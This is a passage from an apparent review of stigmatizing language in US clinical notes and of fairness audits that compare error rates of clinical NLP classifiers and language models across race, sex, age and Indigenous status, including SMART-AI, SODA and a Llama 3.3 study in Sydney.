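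Sun and colleagues point out that a clinician may write "noncompliant" about someone who cannot afford the treatment or has reason to distrust the hospital. The word may be accurate, but it blames the patient for something outside their control.

The racial gap doesn't appear everywhere. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 million notes about 851,130 adults in New York City's public hospital system. At least one stigmatizing term appeared in the notes of 4.7% of white patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment, the odds were still somewhat higher for white patients than for Black patients.

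Part of the disagreement may come from which words each study included. The New York list had nine terms, including "belligerent", "combative" and "unpleasant". It left out "refused" and "nonadherent", which were among the most common descriptors in Chicago. Clinicians might describe Black patients more often as not following treatment, but not more often as aggressive. The hospitals also serve different populations, which may contribute to the disagreement.

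In maternity care, *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* found higher odds of negative descriptors for Black patients in five types of note. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* also found more stigmatizing language for Black patients, but their notes also had 1.19 times the odds of containing language that respects the patient's choices. Both kinds of language may be more common for Black patients partly because more is written about them.

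*Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* (Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2024) used a program to score 12,905 outpatient notes about 1,562 patients against large dictionaries of emotional and social words, a broader measure than a list of insults. The researchers expected eight kinds of word, and the length of the notes, to differ by race and ethnicity. Notes about Black patients scored higher on negative adjectives (0.07 above a baseline of 0.42) and slightly higher on fear and disgust words. Notes about Hispanic patients had fewer positive adjectives, trust verbs and joy words.

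The other predictions failed. Words about well-being, politics and respect did not differ between groups, and neither did note length. Of 18 comparisons, five were significant at the 5% level and three at the 1% level. The choice of negative adjectives depended far more on the physician who wrote the note than on the patient.

The differences that did appear are hard to interpret because the models adjusted for age but not for how ill the patients were. The dictionary's fear and disgust words include "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress", which are routine in notes on patients with complications. Bilotta and colleagues asked 27 clinicians whether more negative adjectives for minority patients would indicate bias, and the average answer was 8.6 out of 10. But the examples they gave included "unkind" and "stupid", which are not typical of a diabetes note.

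### Words about drug use and homelessness

The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's guide "Words Matter" recommends "substance use" over "substance abuse" and advises against terms such as "addict". Researchers who searched for terms from this guide found very different rates. Himmelstein and colleagues report the lowest, 3.4% for patients with a substance use disorder. *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2023) found listed terms in 18.4% of 546,309 notes about patients with substance-related diagnoses. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* (Bradford, Bratches and colleagues, 2024) found them in 29% of 221 hospital stays in California. The paper *Words matter* found them in 81.1% of notes about people seeking medication for opioid addiction in Texas.

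The totals depend heavily on the word "abuse", which accounted for 63 of the 66 terms in Bradford and colleagues' study. The official diagnosis codes also use "abuse", so a doctor who writes it may only be copying the name of a diagnosis. Harsher labels are rare. Himmelstein and colleagues found "abuser" 22 times in their whole sample and did not find "junkie" at all. Their headline rate seems to leave out most uses of "abuse", since the word appeared 3,478 times in notes about patients with a substance use disorder, but they counted only 209 of those notes as stigmatizing.

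In the study of 546,309 notes, most differences between patient groups were modest. The odds of the terms being used were 1.17 times as high for men as for women and 0.88 times as high for Hispanic patients as for non-Hispanic patients, but less than half as high for Asian patients as for white patients. Professions differed much more. Nurses used the terms least (4.1%) and physician assistants most (46.9%). If some groups of patients see physician assistants more often, their records will contain more of this language even if every clinician writes about all patients in the same way.

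These studies provide little evidence on whether clinicians record drug use more readily for some groups, because most of them selected patients who already had a drug-related diagnosis. The nearest evidence is from Himmelstein and colleagues' full sample, in which "abuse", "abuser" and "drug seeking" were more common in notes about Black patients. However, about 16% of the Black patients and 12% of the white patients had a diagnosed substance use disorder, so some excess would be expected. The diagnosis itself depends on whom clinicians ask and test. The search for these terms also ignored context, so "denies alcohol abuse" would count the same as "alcohol abuse".

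In both studies that looked at homeless patients, their records contained more negative wording. In New York, 15.9% of patients who had experienced homelessness had at least one stigmatizing term in their notes, compared with 3.1% of all patients. The adjusted odds were 2.4 times as high. Bradford and colleagues found almost the same odds ratio, 2.44, but with a wide confidence interval (1.03 to 5.90). They found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule out a difference.

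Some of the New York difference may come from the counting method. Gogia and colleagues marked a patient if any note contained a term, so patients with more notes were more likely to be marked. They adjusted for outpatient and emergency visits but not for hospital stays, where the terms were most common. Neither study examined how clinicians describe housing, for example whether they write "homeless" or "staying with a cousin", although the wording affects whether software recognises the situation.

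### Opioids and sickle cell disease

Sickle cell disease causes attacks of severe pain that doctors often treat with opioids, and in the United States most people who have it are Black. Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, tried to determine how much of the negative language about these patients is related to race, pain or opioids. They used essentially the same Chicago notes and descriptors as Sun and colleagues, so their results extend the earlier finding but do not independently confirm it.

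| Patient group | Notes with a negative descriptor |
|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | 15% |
| Opioid use disorder, no sickle cell disease | 14% |
| Black patients, no sickle cell disease | 7% |
| Chronic pain, no sickle cell disease | 7% |
| Non-Black patients with none of these conditions | 3% |

After adjustment, patients with sickle cell disease had 2.46 times the odds of other Black patients and about the same odds as patients with opioid use disorder (odds ratio 0.76, interval 0.42 to 1.38). In the full sample, opioid use disorder had 1.4 times the effect of being Black and four times the effect of chronic pain.

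Wesevich and colleagues suggest that clinicians confuse opioid treatment with opioid addiction. This is plausible, but 84 of the 243 patients with sickle cell disease also had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and the main models did not separate them from the rest. There is no diagnosis code for long-term opioid treatment, so the team could not identify a comparison group of patients who took prescribed opioids without being addicted. When they compared only Black patients, those with sickle cell disease had about half the odds of those with opioid use disorder (0.49), which suggests that clinicians distinguish between the two groups to some extent.

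The most common descriptor was "refuse", which appeared in 6% of notes about patients with sickle cell disease. Some of those patients did refuse something, but the study did not check what they refused or why.

### "Denies" and "claims"

A clinician who writes "claims he stopped drinking" casts more doubt on the patient than one who writes "stopped drinking". *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* describes an earlier study by the same team, in which notes about Black patients at an academic internal medicine clinic contained more direct quotations, words expressing doubt and phrases presenting the patient's history as hearsay. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* examined 54,936 admission notes by 1,249 clinicians and also found that, after adjustment, notes about Black patients contained more doubt language than notes about white patients.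 But most notes contained some doubt language whatever the patient's race, and the paper acknowledges that doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years.

"Denies" is a particular problem in social histories, where it is the standard way to record a "no". Extractors assign the status "none" to both "denies drugs" and "does not use drugs". If "denies drugs" is more common in one group's notes, clinicians may believe those patients less or may ask them about drugs more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the share of each group's negative answers that are recorded with "denies".

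Other words counted as expressing doubt raise a similar difficulty. *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language* acknowledges that it counted "states", which nurses often use simply to report a symptom.

### Misgendering, and software that looks for stigma

Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, studied notes about people whose gender identity goes beyond the usual categories of male and female, including transgender and nonbinary patients. They used keywords to find 366 such notes in a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and chose 388 other notes from it, aiming for a similar mix of age, race and language. Even so, 46% of the notes about gender-expansive patients concerned people under 30, compared with 11% of the others. They labelled a note as stigmatizing if it contained any doubt about the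 patient's credibility, blame for not following treatment, negative descriptor, or misgendering (words that conflict with the patient's stated gender).

By this definition, 62.3% of the notes about gender-expansive patients were stigmatizing, compared with 25.5% of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 4.87 (3.54 to 6.70). Only gender-expansive patients' notes were checked for misgendering, and 152 of the 366 contained it. When misgendering was not counted, their rate fell to 41.8% and the odds ratio to 2.12 (1.54 to 2.91). More than half of the gap in rates therefore came from misgendering, but a substantial difference remained.

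Bias may not explain all of that remaining difference. The labels covered phrases such as "Pt agitated" and "medication non-compliance", and the models adjusted for race, age and language but not for diagnosis or the length of the note. The keywords also favoured notes in which clinicians discussed gender openly. In the same models, with misgendering left out, Black patients' odds were 2.33 times those of white patients.

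Misgendering, unlike the other categories, is a factual error as well as a matter of tone. It could also disrupt extraction rules that compare pronouns with the patient's listed sex, such as the one in the Kaiser housing software.

Xue and colleagues also trained software to detect stigmatizing notes and tested it on 151 notes. The best model was 83% accurate, but it wrongly flagged 7 of the 27 harmless notes about gender-expansive patients and 6 of the 59 harmless notes about others. BERT, a widely used language model, wrongly flagged 14 of the 27 and 5 of the 59. It may have learned to treat words about gender as a sign of stigma. A detector trained on other hospital notes, which the team applied without further training, instead missed more of the stigmatizing language about gender-expansive patients.

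The team then set a separate decision threshold for each group, which cut the best model's gap in false positive rates from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points with almost no change in accuracy. The test was so small that this improvement amounts to two fewer false alarms in one group and one more in the other. Leaving misgendering out of the definition reduced the gap more, to 3.7 points, even without separate thresholds.

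### Greater need or closer scrutiny

Suppose that notes record drug use for 80 of 1,000 patients in group A and 40 of 1,000 in group B. Drug use may be more common in group A, or clinicians may ask its members about it more often. Even if patients answer truthfully and clinicians write down every "yes", either difference could produce these totals.

| Explanation | Asked in A | Said yes in A | Asked in B | Said yes in B |
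|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater need | 500 | 80 (16%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |
| Closer scrutiny | 800 | 80 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Researchers can tell the two explanations apart if they know how many patients were asked. Structured screening records like those at UNC contain this number because they keep negative answers too. A free-text note that says "denies drugs" also shows that someone asked, but such notes keep only some negative answers because clinicians may not write down a "no."

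Even with these numbers, the comparison can mislead if clinicians choose whom to ask. If a doctor asks only those patients in group B who show signs of drug use, many of them will say yes, and drug use in group B will look more common than it is. Asking everyone the same question avoids this problem.

There is direct evidence that Black patients are scrutinized more closely for drug use. In a 2018 study by Gaither and colleagues, cited by Wesevich and colleagues, Black patients taking opioids for chronic pain were almost twice as likely as white patients to have a urine test for illicit drugs. More testing produces more positive results in the record even if both groups use drugs equally. Greater need and closer scrutiny can also occur together. Homeless patients have more health problems and spend more time in emergency departments, which gives staff more chances to ask about drugs and to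 write something unkind.

Studies of wording need a comparable check that holds the patient's behaviour constant. Pharmacy records show who collected their medicines, so researchers could take patients who missed the same number of refills and compare how often clinicians called them "noncompliant". Himmelstein and colleagues' test with neutral terms is a step in this direction, but it compares words only with other words, not with an independent measure of what patients did.

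None of the large wording studies checked whether the notes were true. To examine this, Hirsch and colleagues interviewed 88 women in poor rural communities and compared what they said with their medical records. In a preliminary review, the notes covered work, transport, money and childhood trauma, but did not always match the needs the women described. Some women had hidden things from their clinicians out of fear or shame, while others had disclosed them but felt they were not taken seriously. The 2022 paper is mainly a study plan, so it gives no error rates. Although 35 of the women were Black or Latina, it does not yet compare the accuracy of their records with that of white women's records.

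## Audits of extraction systems by patient group

A subgroup audit runs a system on labelled records and compares its error rates across groups of patients. Differences between groups' notes do not always lead to differences in error rates, so researchers have to measure the errors directly. They audited classifiers before they audited extractors. A classifier assigns a patient's notes one label, such as "opioid misuse", without extracting the statements that support it. In *Identifying Social Determinants of Health from Clinical Narratives*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier study that compared the accuracy of extracted social information by race or gender.

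### An opioid classifier that missed more Black patients

In *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021) audited software that flags opioid misuse in hospital patients. They used the 1,000 records from its original dataset and 53,974 from its external validation, drawn from two health systems. Among patients with opioid misuse, the classifier missed 32% of Black patients and 17% of white patients.

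How far to trust that gap depends on the size of the groups. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar set of 54,095 patients, in which 336 Black and 196 white patients reported opioid misuse on a questionnaire. With groups of that size, a 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same gap in the original 1,000 records would be less certain.

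The direction of the gap is surprising. If clinicians question and test Black patients more closely about drugs, those patients' notes should contain more evidence of drug use, and software should miss fewer cases among them. The classifier also seemed to rely on much the same evidence across racial groups. When Thompson and colleagues fitted a simpler model to its predictions, "heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the most influential terms in every group.

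However, the Black patients whom the classifier missed were unusually ill. They had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the white patients it missed, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients it found. They were therefore among the patients whom a lack of treatment could harm most. Notes about critically ill patients may focus on the illness and mention drugs only briefly, which would make misuse harder to detect.

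Thompson and colleagues then recalibrated the classifier by adjusting its output after training. The gap in missed cases disappeared and the other error rates barely changed. But when most patients don't have the condition, even a small rise in the false positive rate can affect many people. Cutting the miss rate from 32% to 17% among the 336 Black patients with misuse would identify about 50 more of them. If the false positive rate among the 17,232 Black patients without misuse also rose by half a percentage point, another 86 people would be falsely labeled.

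Researchers who built a similar classifier for unhealthy alcohol use also audited it and found that the disadvantaged group depended on the kind of patient. Among patients hospitalized with injuries, the classifier underestimated risk for Hispanic patients compared with white patients. Among medical and surgical patients, it underestimated risk for Black patients compared with white patients, and for patients aged 18 to 44 compared with older patients. An audit on one ward may therefore be misleading about which groups are disadvantaged on another.

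### SMART-AI: similar misses, more wrong alerts

Several of the same researchers later built SMART-AI, which flags misuse of alcohol, opioids and other drugs together. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) took its reference standard from a screening programme at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. Staff asked patients about heavy drinking and drug use in the past year, and gave a full questionnaire to those who reported any. They stored the scores outside the notes, so the software could not read them.

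SMART-AI was trained on notes from the first 24 hours of 54,915 hospital stays and tested on 16,917 stays from 2020. It missed 18% of Black patients and 19% of white patients with substance misuse, but 29% of its alerts about Black patients were wrong, compared with 22% for white patients.

Afshar and colleagues describe the false positive rates for Black and white patients as similar, but their results list rates of 3% and 1%, respectively. Recalculating from the other published figures gives more precise rates of 2.6% and 1.4%, so a Black patient without misuse was almost twice as likely as a white one to receive a false alert. The table below uses false positive rates recalculated in this way.

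| Group | Stays with misuse | Misses | False positive rate | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 445 of 6,190 (7.2%) | 18% | 2.6% | 29% |
| White | 353 of 6,156 (5.7%) | 19% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Women | 315 of 9,944 (3.2%) | 22% | 1.0% | 29% |
| Men | 708 of 6,973 (10.2%) | 16% | 3.2% | 25% |
| Aged 18 to 44 | 433 of 5,336 (8.1%) | 16% | 1.7% | 19% |
| Aged 45 and over | 590 of 11,581 (5.1%) | 18% | 1.9% | 30% |

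The share of alerts that were wrong differed between the two age groups mostly because misuse was rarer among older patients, since the groups' false positive rates were nearly equal.

Prevalence cannot explain the racial gap, because misuse was more common among Black patients, which should have made their alerts more reliable. If Black patients had had the same false positive rate as white patients, only about 18% of their alerts would have been wrong.

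The figures for men and women are a real example of the conflict between fairness criteria that Chouldechova described. A man without misuse was three times as likely to be flagged as a woman without misuse. But an alert about a woman was slightly more likely to be wrong, because far fewer women had misuse. The software also missed more women, perhaps because the questionnaire counted women as misusing alcohol from a score of 5 and men from a score of 8. The women's group therefore included milder drinking that clinicians may not have written down.

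Some of the alerts counted as wrong may have been right. Of the 1,091 patients whom SMART-AI flagged, 982 had a diagnosis code for substance misuse and 109 did not. About 273 of the alerts were wrong when checked against the questionnaires, so at least 164 of these were for patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with a substance problem.

Some of these patients may have hidden their drug use from the staff who screened them. Others may have stopped more than a year earlier or been misdiagnosed. If Black patients were more afraid to answer truthfully, SMART-AI was more accurate for them than the audit suggests, but if clinicians diagnosed them too readily, its output reproduced their mistake. Afshar and colleagues think the system may overestimate the risk for Black patients. They also note that heroin use has long been a problem among middle-aged Black people in Chicago, so the training records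 contained more such patients than most hospitals see.

The audit combined all three kinds of misuse, which could hide a gap between patient groups in one of them. Across all patients, SMART-AI missed 13% of opioid misuse, 23% of alcohol misuse and 40% of other drug misuse, and 61% of its alerts for other drug misuse were wrong. Black patients accounted for 65 of the 104 people who misused only other drugs, so the substances involved may explain part of the racial difference in either direction.

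The audit leaves out nearly half of the hospital's patients, because staff screened only 54% of stays in 2020. In earlier years, unscreened patients were older than screened patients, and more of them died in hospital or left against medical advice. Nobody knows how evenly the software performs across groups of unscreened patients, although a hospital would most need an automatic screen for them.

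### SODA's accuracy by race

Yu and colleagues built SODA at the University of Florida. It finds the words for 19 kinds of social information, including drug use, employment and living condition, and links details such as "1 pack a day" to them. The team labelled 629 notes about cancer patients and kept 126 for testing. The strict scores below count an extraction as correct only if it covers exactly the words that the annotators marked.

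| Group | Patients | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92 | 93% | 88% | 0.90 |
| Black | 41 | 83% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Other | 16 | 79% | 70% | 0.75 |
| Men | 37 | 95% | 90% | 0.92 |
| Women | 85 | 90% | 87% | 0.88 |

Yu and colleagues count patients in each group instead of notes, and they do not explain why the counts are inconsistent. The racial groups add up to 149 patients and the gender groups to 122, while the test set has 126 notes.

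One audit emphasises a 16-point gap between white patients and the "Other" group, which combines Asian, American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. That group has only 16 people, so a few unusual notes could produce the whole gap. For example, twelve patients with a score of 0.90 and four with a score of 0.30 would average 0.75. Each test note contains about 21 labelled items, but items from the same note are not independent evidence.

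SODA's F1 was similar for Black patients (0.87) and white patients (0.90), but its errors differed. It missed fewer of the facts in Black patients' notes (9% against 12%), but more of what it extracted from them was wrong (17% against 7%). Disagreements about where a phrase begins or ends do not explain the higher error rate among extractions for Black patients. Under lenient scoring, which accepts any overlap with the annotators' words, 15% of the extractions for Black patients and 5% of those for white patients were still wrong.

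Yu and colleagues suggest that the software may have done worse for the smaller groups because the sample contained fewer of their notes, and they plan to label more. This could explain the result for the "Other" group. It explains the result for Black patients less well, since too few examples would more likely cause a model to miss facts than to report extra ones.

Differences between clinics may also explain some of the racial gap, if Black and white patients tend to see different specialists who write notes in different ways. When the team applied the cancer model to patients at the same hospital who were taking opioids, its strict F1 for finding social information fell from 0.91 to 0.82. This drop was larger than the entire gap between Black and white patients with cancer. Further training on a small set of the opioid patients' notes raised the score only to 0.84.

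These scores are also weak evidence of accuracy on housing or money. The 629 notes contain 1,998 mentions of tobacco use but only 129 of living condition and 97 of financial constraint. A random fifth of the notes would include about 26 mentions of living condition, too few to divide by race. Yu and colleagues give no accuracy by race for any single category. They also chose only notes with at least three different social keywords, so the test leaves out notes that mention a patient's housing once in passing.

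### What SODA found in the wider records

Yu and colleagues then ran SODA on the notes of 26,015 people with breast, lung or colorectal cancer. For each topic, they calculated an "extraction ratio", the share of patients with at least one mention of it. SODA found a living condition for 64% of Black patients, 50% of white patients and 46% of the "Other" group. The ratios for abuse were 55%, 42% and 34%, and those for financial constraint were 42%, 30% and 28%.

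These figures reflect how often a subject comes up in patients' records, plus the software's errors, rather than rates of hardship. SODA found a mention of drug use for 96% of Black and 92% of white patients, and most of those mentions must be notes that the patient denies using drugs.

Closer scrutiny of Black patients for stigmatized problems does not explain the whole pattern either. Black patients had the higher ratio in 18 of the 19 categories, including education (95% against 88%) and physical activity (47% against 35%), and the two groups were equal in the other one. A clinician who suspects a patient of drug use has no particular reason to write more about exercise. Black patients may have had more notes, or more visits to clinics that fill in a long social history form.

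False extractions could add to the difference. The average patient in these cohorts had about 150 notes, and a mention in any one of them was enough for the patient to be counted. Suppose that half of the patients in each group had a real mention of living condition, and that SODA extracted no false mentions for white patients but extracted one from 1 in every 1,000 notes about Black patients. About 14% of the Black patients without a real mention would then gain a false one. That would raise their ratio from 50% to 57%, halfway to the 64% that Yu and colleagues report. A test on 41 Black patients is far too small to detect an error that occurs in one note in a thousand.

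Yu and colleagues cite research on housing discrimination and transport problems among Black Americans as a possible explanation for the higher ratios. They leave open whether the ratios match patients' real circumstances.

### People who inject drugs in Sydney

*Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent audit of a prompted language model. The team used the discharge summaries of 859 patients from the infectious diseases service at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. One researcher read every summary and identified 149 people who had injected drugs, recently or in the past. The team then gave the summaries to eight models that run on a hospital's own computers, without training them for the task.

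Meta's Llama 3.3 was the best model overall. It identified 82% of the patients who had injected drugs and wrongly flagged one who had not. The best combination of diagnosis codes identified 32%.

The model did much worse for older patients. Among people who had injected drugs, it found 107 of the 121 under 52 (88%), but only 15 of the 28 aged 52 and over (54%). With so few older patients, the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 33% to 71%, but even 71% is well below the result for younger patients.

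The model may do worse on older patients because their notes more often mention injecting only indirectly. Of the 27 people it missed, 17 had summaries that described past injecting, often in subtle or indirect words. Older patients are more likely to have stopped injecting years ago, and a doctor may refer to that only in a phrase. A better prompt with examples of such phrases might narrow the gap between age groups without any adjustment for age.

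The model showed no comparable gap by sex. Among patients who had injected drugs, it identified 85% of the women and 80% of the men. It identified 89% of the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients in this group and 80% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Goodman‐Meza and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the model flagged Aboriginal patients less often than other patients. Their comparison of how often it flagged each group, under the heading "demographic parity", lists 0.579 for Aboriginal patients and 0.883 for the others, but the rest of their figures show that it flagged Aboriginal patients more often.

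| Step | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 76 | 779 |
| Had injected drugs | 35 | 114 |
| Correctly flagged | 35 × 0.886 = 31 | 114 × 0.798 = 91 |
| Wrongly flagged | 41 × (1 − 0.976) = 1 | 665 × (1 − 1.000) = 0 |
| Share flagged | 32 ÷ 76 = 42% | 91 ÷ 779 = 12% |
| Share not flagged | 44 ÷ 76 = 58% | 688 ÷ 779 = 88% |

The published values match the last row, so they are the share of patients the model did not flag. The model flagged Aboriginal patients about 3.6 times as often as other patients. The figures for age are reversed in the same way, and the model actually flagged 24% of younger patients and 4% of older ones.

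Most of the difference in the Aboriginal patients' figures reflects the content of the summaries, since the reviewer identified injecting in 46% of their summaries and 15% of the others. But a hospital that trusted the published sentence might try to make the model flag more Aboriginal patients, even though they already receive this label far more often than anyone else.

The only false positive in the study involved an Aboriginal patient. One error among 41 people is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 13%, while the rate for the 665 non-Indigenous patients is almost certainly below 1%. The study cannot show whether the two rates differ.

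The audit covers only the question of whether a patient had ever injected drugs, on which Llama 3.3 made few false positives. The model did worse on harder questions. It flagged about 41 patients for misusing prescription opioids, but only 11 of those flags were correct. The wrong ones were usually cases where it mistook pain treatment for misuse. It also wrongly marked 71 patients as having injected in the past month. The audit did not check whether these errors differ between groups, which they easily could, for example if one group receives more opioids for chronic pain.

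### Housing, and how rare audits are

None of these audits compares error rates for homelessness or living status between patient groups, although software developers have worked on housing more than on any other social subject. Of the 142 studies reviewed by Rajwal and colleagues, 72 dealt with housing instability. The test of the Kaiser system for homelessness was too small to break down by race.

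The closest result for housing is in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026), which describes a system at Kaiser Permanente Northern California that predicts whether patients will report trouble with food, money or housing. Its performance was steady across racial and ethnic groups, but only moderate. It ranked a patient with such trouble above one without it 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because the system estimates risk from the health record as a whole, this result shows little about how well software extracts housing status from a sentence about a shelter.

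Reviews describe audits as uncommon but do not agree on how many there are. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* calls fairness evaluations uncommon. It finds the most developed evidence for opioids, the only substance for which it identified a screening tool in live use. Razzano reviewed 17 American studies that covered low-income patients and found that "several" reported different performance across socioeconomic or racial groups.

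The quality checks in reviews do little to encourage audits. Rajwal and colleagues rated 116 of their 142 studies as having a low risk of bias. Their six-item checklist includes an item on whether a study describes its patients' demographics but none on whether it reports accuracy for each group, so a study could get full marks without reporting any subgroup results.

The audits of SMART-AI, SODA and the Sydney model cover race, sex or age, but not income. Razzano cites a 2022 study by Juhn and colleagues of software for children with asthma, in which the balanced error rate for the poorest quarter of children was 1.35 times the rate for the rest. Among poorer children, 41% had missing records, compared with 24% of better-off children. That software was a prediction model, but gaps in the record would affect an extractor at least as much.

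### Where the audits agree and where they clash

| System | Reference standard | Group sizes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid classifier (Thompson and colleagues) | Questionnaires in the larger dataset | About 336 Black and 196 white patients with misuse in that dataset | Misses: 32% Black, 17% white |
| SMART-AI (Afshar and colleagues) | Questionnaires | 445 Black and 353 white stays with misuse | Misses: 18% Black, 19% white. Wrong alerts: 29% Black, 22% white |
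| SODA (Yu and colleagues) | Annotators' labels on the notes | 92 white, 41 Black and 16 other patients | Strict F1: 0.90 white, 0.87 Black, 0.75 other |
| Llama 3.3 in Sydney (Goodman‐Meza and colleagues) | One reviewer's labels on the notes | 121 people under 52 and 28 aged 52 and over who had injected drugs | Misses: 12% under 52, 46% aged 52 and over |

The clearest agreement between SMART-AI and SODA is that false positives made up a larger share of the positive results for Black patients. The two findings support each other because the systems, hospitals and reference standards were different. Some of the excess in SMART-AI could come from patients who did not admit to drug use, but that cannot explain the excess in SODA, where annotators compared the output with the text itself. However, SODA's result comes from only 41 Black patients and covers many harmless facts, such as marital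 status, as well as drug use.

The audits found different racial patterns in misses. The opioid classifier missed almost twice the share of Black patients as of white patients, SMART-AI missed about the same share of each, and SODA missed slightly fewer facts about Black patients. Training data may partly explain the difference, since SMART-AI was trained on more than 50 times as many records as the opioid classifier's original dataset contained. SMART-AI's combined figure could also hide a remaining gap for opioids.

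When the notes are the reference standard, the score doesn't account for information that clinicians left out. SODA's good recall for Black patients therefore doesn't rule out large gaps in their notes, and the opioid classifier's poor result may be partly due to problems in the notes.

The results for age also conflict. The Sydney model missed far more older patients, SMART-AI missed nearly equal shares of both age groups, and the alcohol classifier underestimated the risk for younger patients on medical and surgical wards, so no single correction for age would suit all three. The systems also had different targets. Injecting that ended decades ago appears mainly in older patients' records, whereas SMART-AI was designed to detect misuse within the past year.

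Researchers also disagree about how large a gap between groups must be to matter. Goodman‐Meza and colleagues considered a result acceptable if the ratio of two groups' rates was between 0.80 and 1.25. Thompson and colleagues' opioid classifier would pass that test, because it found 68% of Black patients with misuse and 83% of white patients, a ratio of 0.82. Yet it missed Black patients nearly twice as often (32% versus 17%). The test is lenient when most patients are classified correctly, because the miss rate can then double while the ratio of success rates hardly changes. A hospital that wants to know which patients its software misses should compare the groups' miss rates and check how many patients each rate is based on.

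## Experiments that change the text or the instructions

Audits that compare patient groups use notes about different people, and those notes differ in more than the patient's race or sex. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing a few words in a note and running the software again. Any change in the answer must then come from the changed words or from random variation. Experimenters can also change the instructions instead of the notes, to test whether a better prompt prevents the errors.

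### Drinking as a cue for drug use

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether several models treat drinking as evidence of drug use. Many people who use drugs also drink, but a note that a man drinks wine is not evidence that he takes cocaine. A cue like this, which often goes with the answer but does not support it, is called a shortcut.

The team used social histories from the Boston part of SHAC, the hand-labelled benchmark. They first asked each model to copy out every phrase about drugs in a note, then to choose the status of the drug use from none, current, past or not applicable. The published results cover only notes labelled "none" or unknown for drug use, so every report of current or past use was a false positive.

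The percentages in the paper are consistent with 367 such notes. Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, received no worked examples. It wrongly reported drug use in 96 of the 145 notes that recorded current or past drinking (66%) and in 64 of the other 222 notes (29%).

The published figures are detailed enough to separate drinking from smoking, although many of the drinkers also smoked. The table shows Llama-70B's false positives on the original notes and after the team deleted the words for alcohol or for smoking.

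| Habits recorded in the note | Notes | Original text | Alcohol words deleted | Smoking words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking and smoking | 86 | 63 (73%) | 56 (65%) | 62 (72%) |
| Drinking only | 59 | 33 (56%) | 24 (41%) | 31 (53%) |
| Smoking only | 76 | 36 (47%) | 33 (43%) | 30 (39%) |
| Neither | 146 | 28 (19%) | 23 (16%) | 23 (16%) |

Across all 145 notes that recorded drinking, deleting the alcohol words lowered the false positive rate from 66% to 55%, so the words caused some of the errors but not most of them. Smoking could explain some of the remaining errors, since the team published no results with both the alcohol and smoking words deleted, but it cannot explain those in notes that recorded only drinking. In those notes, the rate fell to 41%, still far above the 16% for notes that recorded neither habit.

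The deletion may have been incomplete. Sakib and colleagues describe removing "triggers", which in SHAC are only the words that signal an event. One of their invented examples is "Patient occasionally uses alcohol". Removing the trigger would leave "Patient occasionally uses", which a reader might take for drug use. If this happened often, the experiment understates how much the mention of alcohol matters. Notes about drinkers may also contain other suggestive words, such as "abuse".

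However, some of the drop could be noise. The rate also fell in the notes that recorded no drinking, from 29% to 25%, though the deletion presumably changed some of those notes too, by removing phrases such as "denies alcohol". The paper reports no repeat runs on unchanged notes, which would show how often the model's answers vary without any deletion.

The results also combine two different mistakes. A model may misread "denies drugs", or it may report drug use when the note doesn't mention drugs. A shortcut seems more likely to matter in the second case, because the note has no statement about drugs for the model to use.

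### Better prompts lower the errors more than the gap

Sakib and colleagues then tried several remedies. They gave the models three worked examples, or up to eight. They asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They also warned the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another and to report only what the note states. Finally, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-8B, on the Boston notes.

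| Model and instructions | Drinking recorded | No drinking recorded | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 48% | 12% | 37 |
| Llama-70B, up to eight examples | 46% | 11% | 35 |
| Llama-70B, warning | 41% | 5% | 35 |
| Llama-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% | 27 |
| Llama-8B, before fine-tuning | 73% | 37% | 36 |
| Llama-8B, after fine-tuning | 32% | 12% | 20 |
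| Med42, three examples | 67% | 16% | 51 |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 63% | 47% | 16 |

Every remedy lowered the false positive rate for Llama-70B, but most barely changed the gap between the two kinds of note. Three examples cut both rates by about 18 points. The warning described the exact mistake the model was making, yet the gap stayed at 35 points, and the ratio between the rates rose from 2.3 to 7.5. The warning seems to have made the model less likely to report drug use in general, without stopping it from treating alcohol as a cue.

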